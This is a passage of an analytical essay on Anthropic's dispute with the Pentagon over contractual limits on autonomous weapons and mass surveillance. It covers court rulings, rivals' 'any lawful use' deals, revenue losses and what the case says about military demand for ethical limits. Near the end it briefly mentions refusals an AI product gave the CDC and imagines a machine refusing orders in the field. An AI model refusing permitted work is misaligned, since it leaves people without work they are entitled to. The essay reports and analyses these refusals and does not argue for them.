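The D.C. Circuit panel's ruling in Anthropic's case may affect everyone who sells software to the government. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

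### What rivals accepted

Hegseth's January order required every AI company that wanted a new contract, including OpenAI and Google, to accept "any lawful use" unless he made an exception. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic.

OpenAI's deal may have included some protection. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on. He dismissed it as "safety theater" and accused them of lying about it. Amodei had just lost the contract to OpenAI, so his opinion is not the best evidence of what the layer does. If it works, the department accepted a technical safeguard from OpenAI while rejecting a contractual limit from Anthropic.

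"Any lawful use" is still a limit, since the law forbids a great deal. But Congress can change the law, and officials can rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so a supplier that relies on either lets the government decide how its product is used.

The rivals faced the same social dilemma as the two robot companies that each left out the constraint. If every leading AI company had refused to drop the two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to force a company to drop them. Once one company agreed, the others could only lose business by holding out. Some of their staff would have preferred a different choice. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

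Hegseth used the department's buying power to insist that every supplier leave out the constraint, though the department could have used that power to make them all include it.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department. This would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

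More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that regulates medicines.

CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the blacklisting has already cost it billions. The figure in Judge Lin's ruling is a forecast that assumes every measure takes full effect, and her injunction stopped most of them within a month.

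The Washington judges doubted that the label had done much damage, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion, though it might have risen further without the label. Still, Anthropic grew quickly while the Pentagon excluded Claude from March onward, so the exclusion alone evidently did not cripple it. The damage could grow now that the court has upheld the ban. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but according to the National Law Review, it isn't clear whether this covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question.

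The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. If the forecast loss of "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the full set of measures would have cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much as losing the Pentagon as a customer. A maker can plan for losing customers who dislike an ethical constraint, but most of this loss would have come from customers who had no objection to the constraint and were afraid of the government.

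### How far this tests military demand

The dispute is good evidence that one buyer, under one administration, would not accept a supplier's limits if it could not remove them. It is much weaker evidence about whether militaries want ethical limits at all.

The Pentagon had used Claude with the same two limits and praised it. Its leaders' policy then changed, and a later administration could change it back. A group of former civilian heads of the armed services and retired senior officers disagreed with Hegseth and supported Anthropic in court. They no longer have to run a war, which may make it easier for them to accept a supplier's terms.

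The department also remained interested in Anthropic's technology despite the dispute. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying it. The agency may have needed the best tool available. A maker with a better product can impose more conditions before its customers leave, though the department was prepared to do more than stop buying from Anthropic.

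The two sides also said they agreed about most of what the limits would have prevented. The department said it did not want weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance was already illegal. It disagreed with Anthropic about who could enforce and change the limits. If the department meant what it said, it might buy a weapon with the same limits as long as its own officers controlled those limits, as they would with Arkin's ethical governor. It might also pay for a weapon that follows the law.

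The department's supporters have a reasonable argument about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses. The department had allowed up to six months to remove Claude from its systems, and a commander can't wait that long if a supplier withdraws its product during a war. But the department could have reduced this risk by keeping a second supplier ready and requiring long notice. Anthropic had disclosed its limits and offered to help with the transition, so the department could end the relationship without making an enemy of the company.

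The case also provides little evidence of how a military would react to a machine that refuses an order in the field. The only recorded refusals are those the CDC encountered, and they came from a product meant for the public. The two limits on the Pentagon's use were written promises. Anthropic could not enforce them and probably would not have noticed a breach. Since the Pentagon would not sign even these, it seems unlikely to accept a supplier's limit that actually stops the machine.

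After the Washington ruling, a maker that wants to sell to the Pentagon also has a legal reason to leave such limits out. Even if the maker discloses what it has trained its product to refuse, the department may still call the training manipulation. The safest course for the maker is to let the department write the rules. This would protect civilians from an officer who breaks those rules, but not from the department itself.
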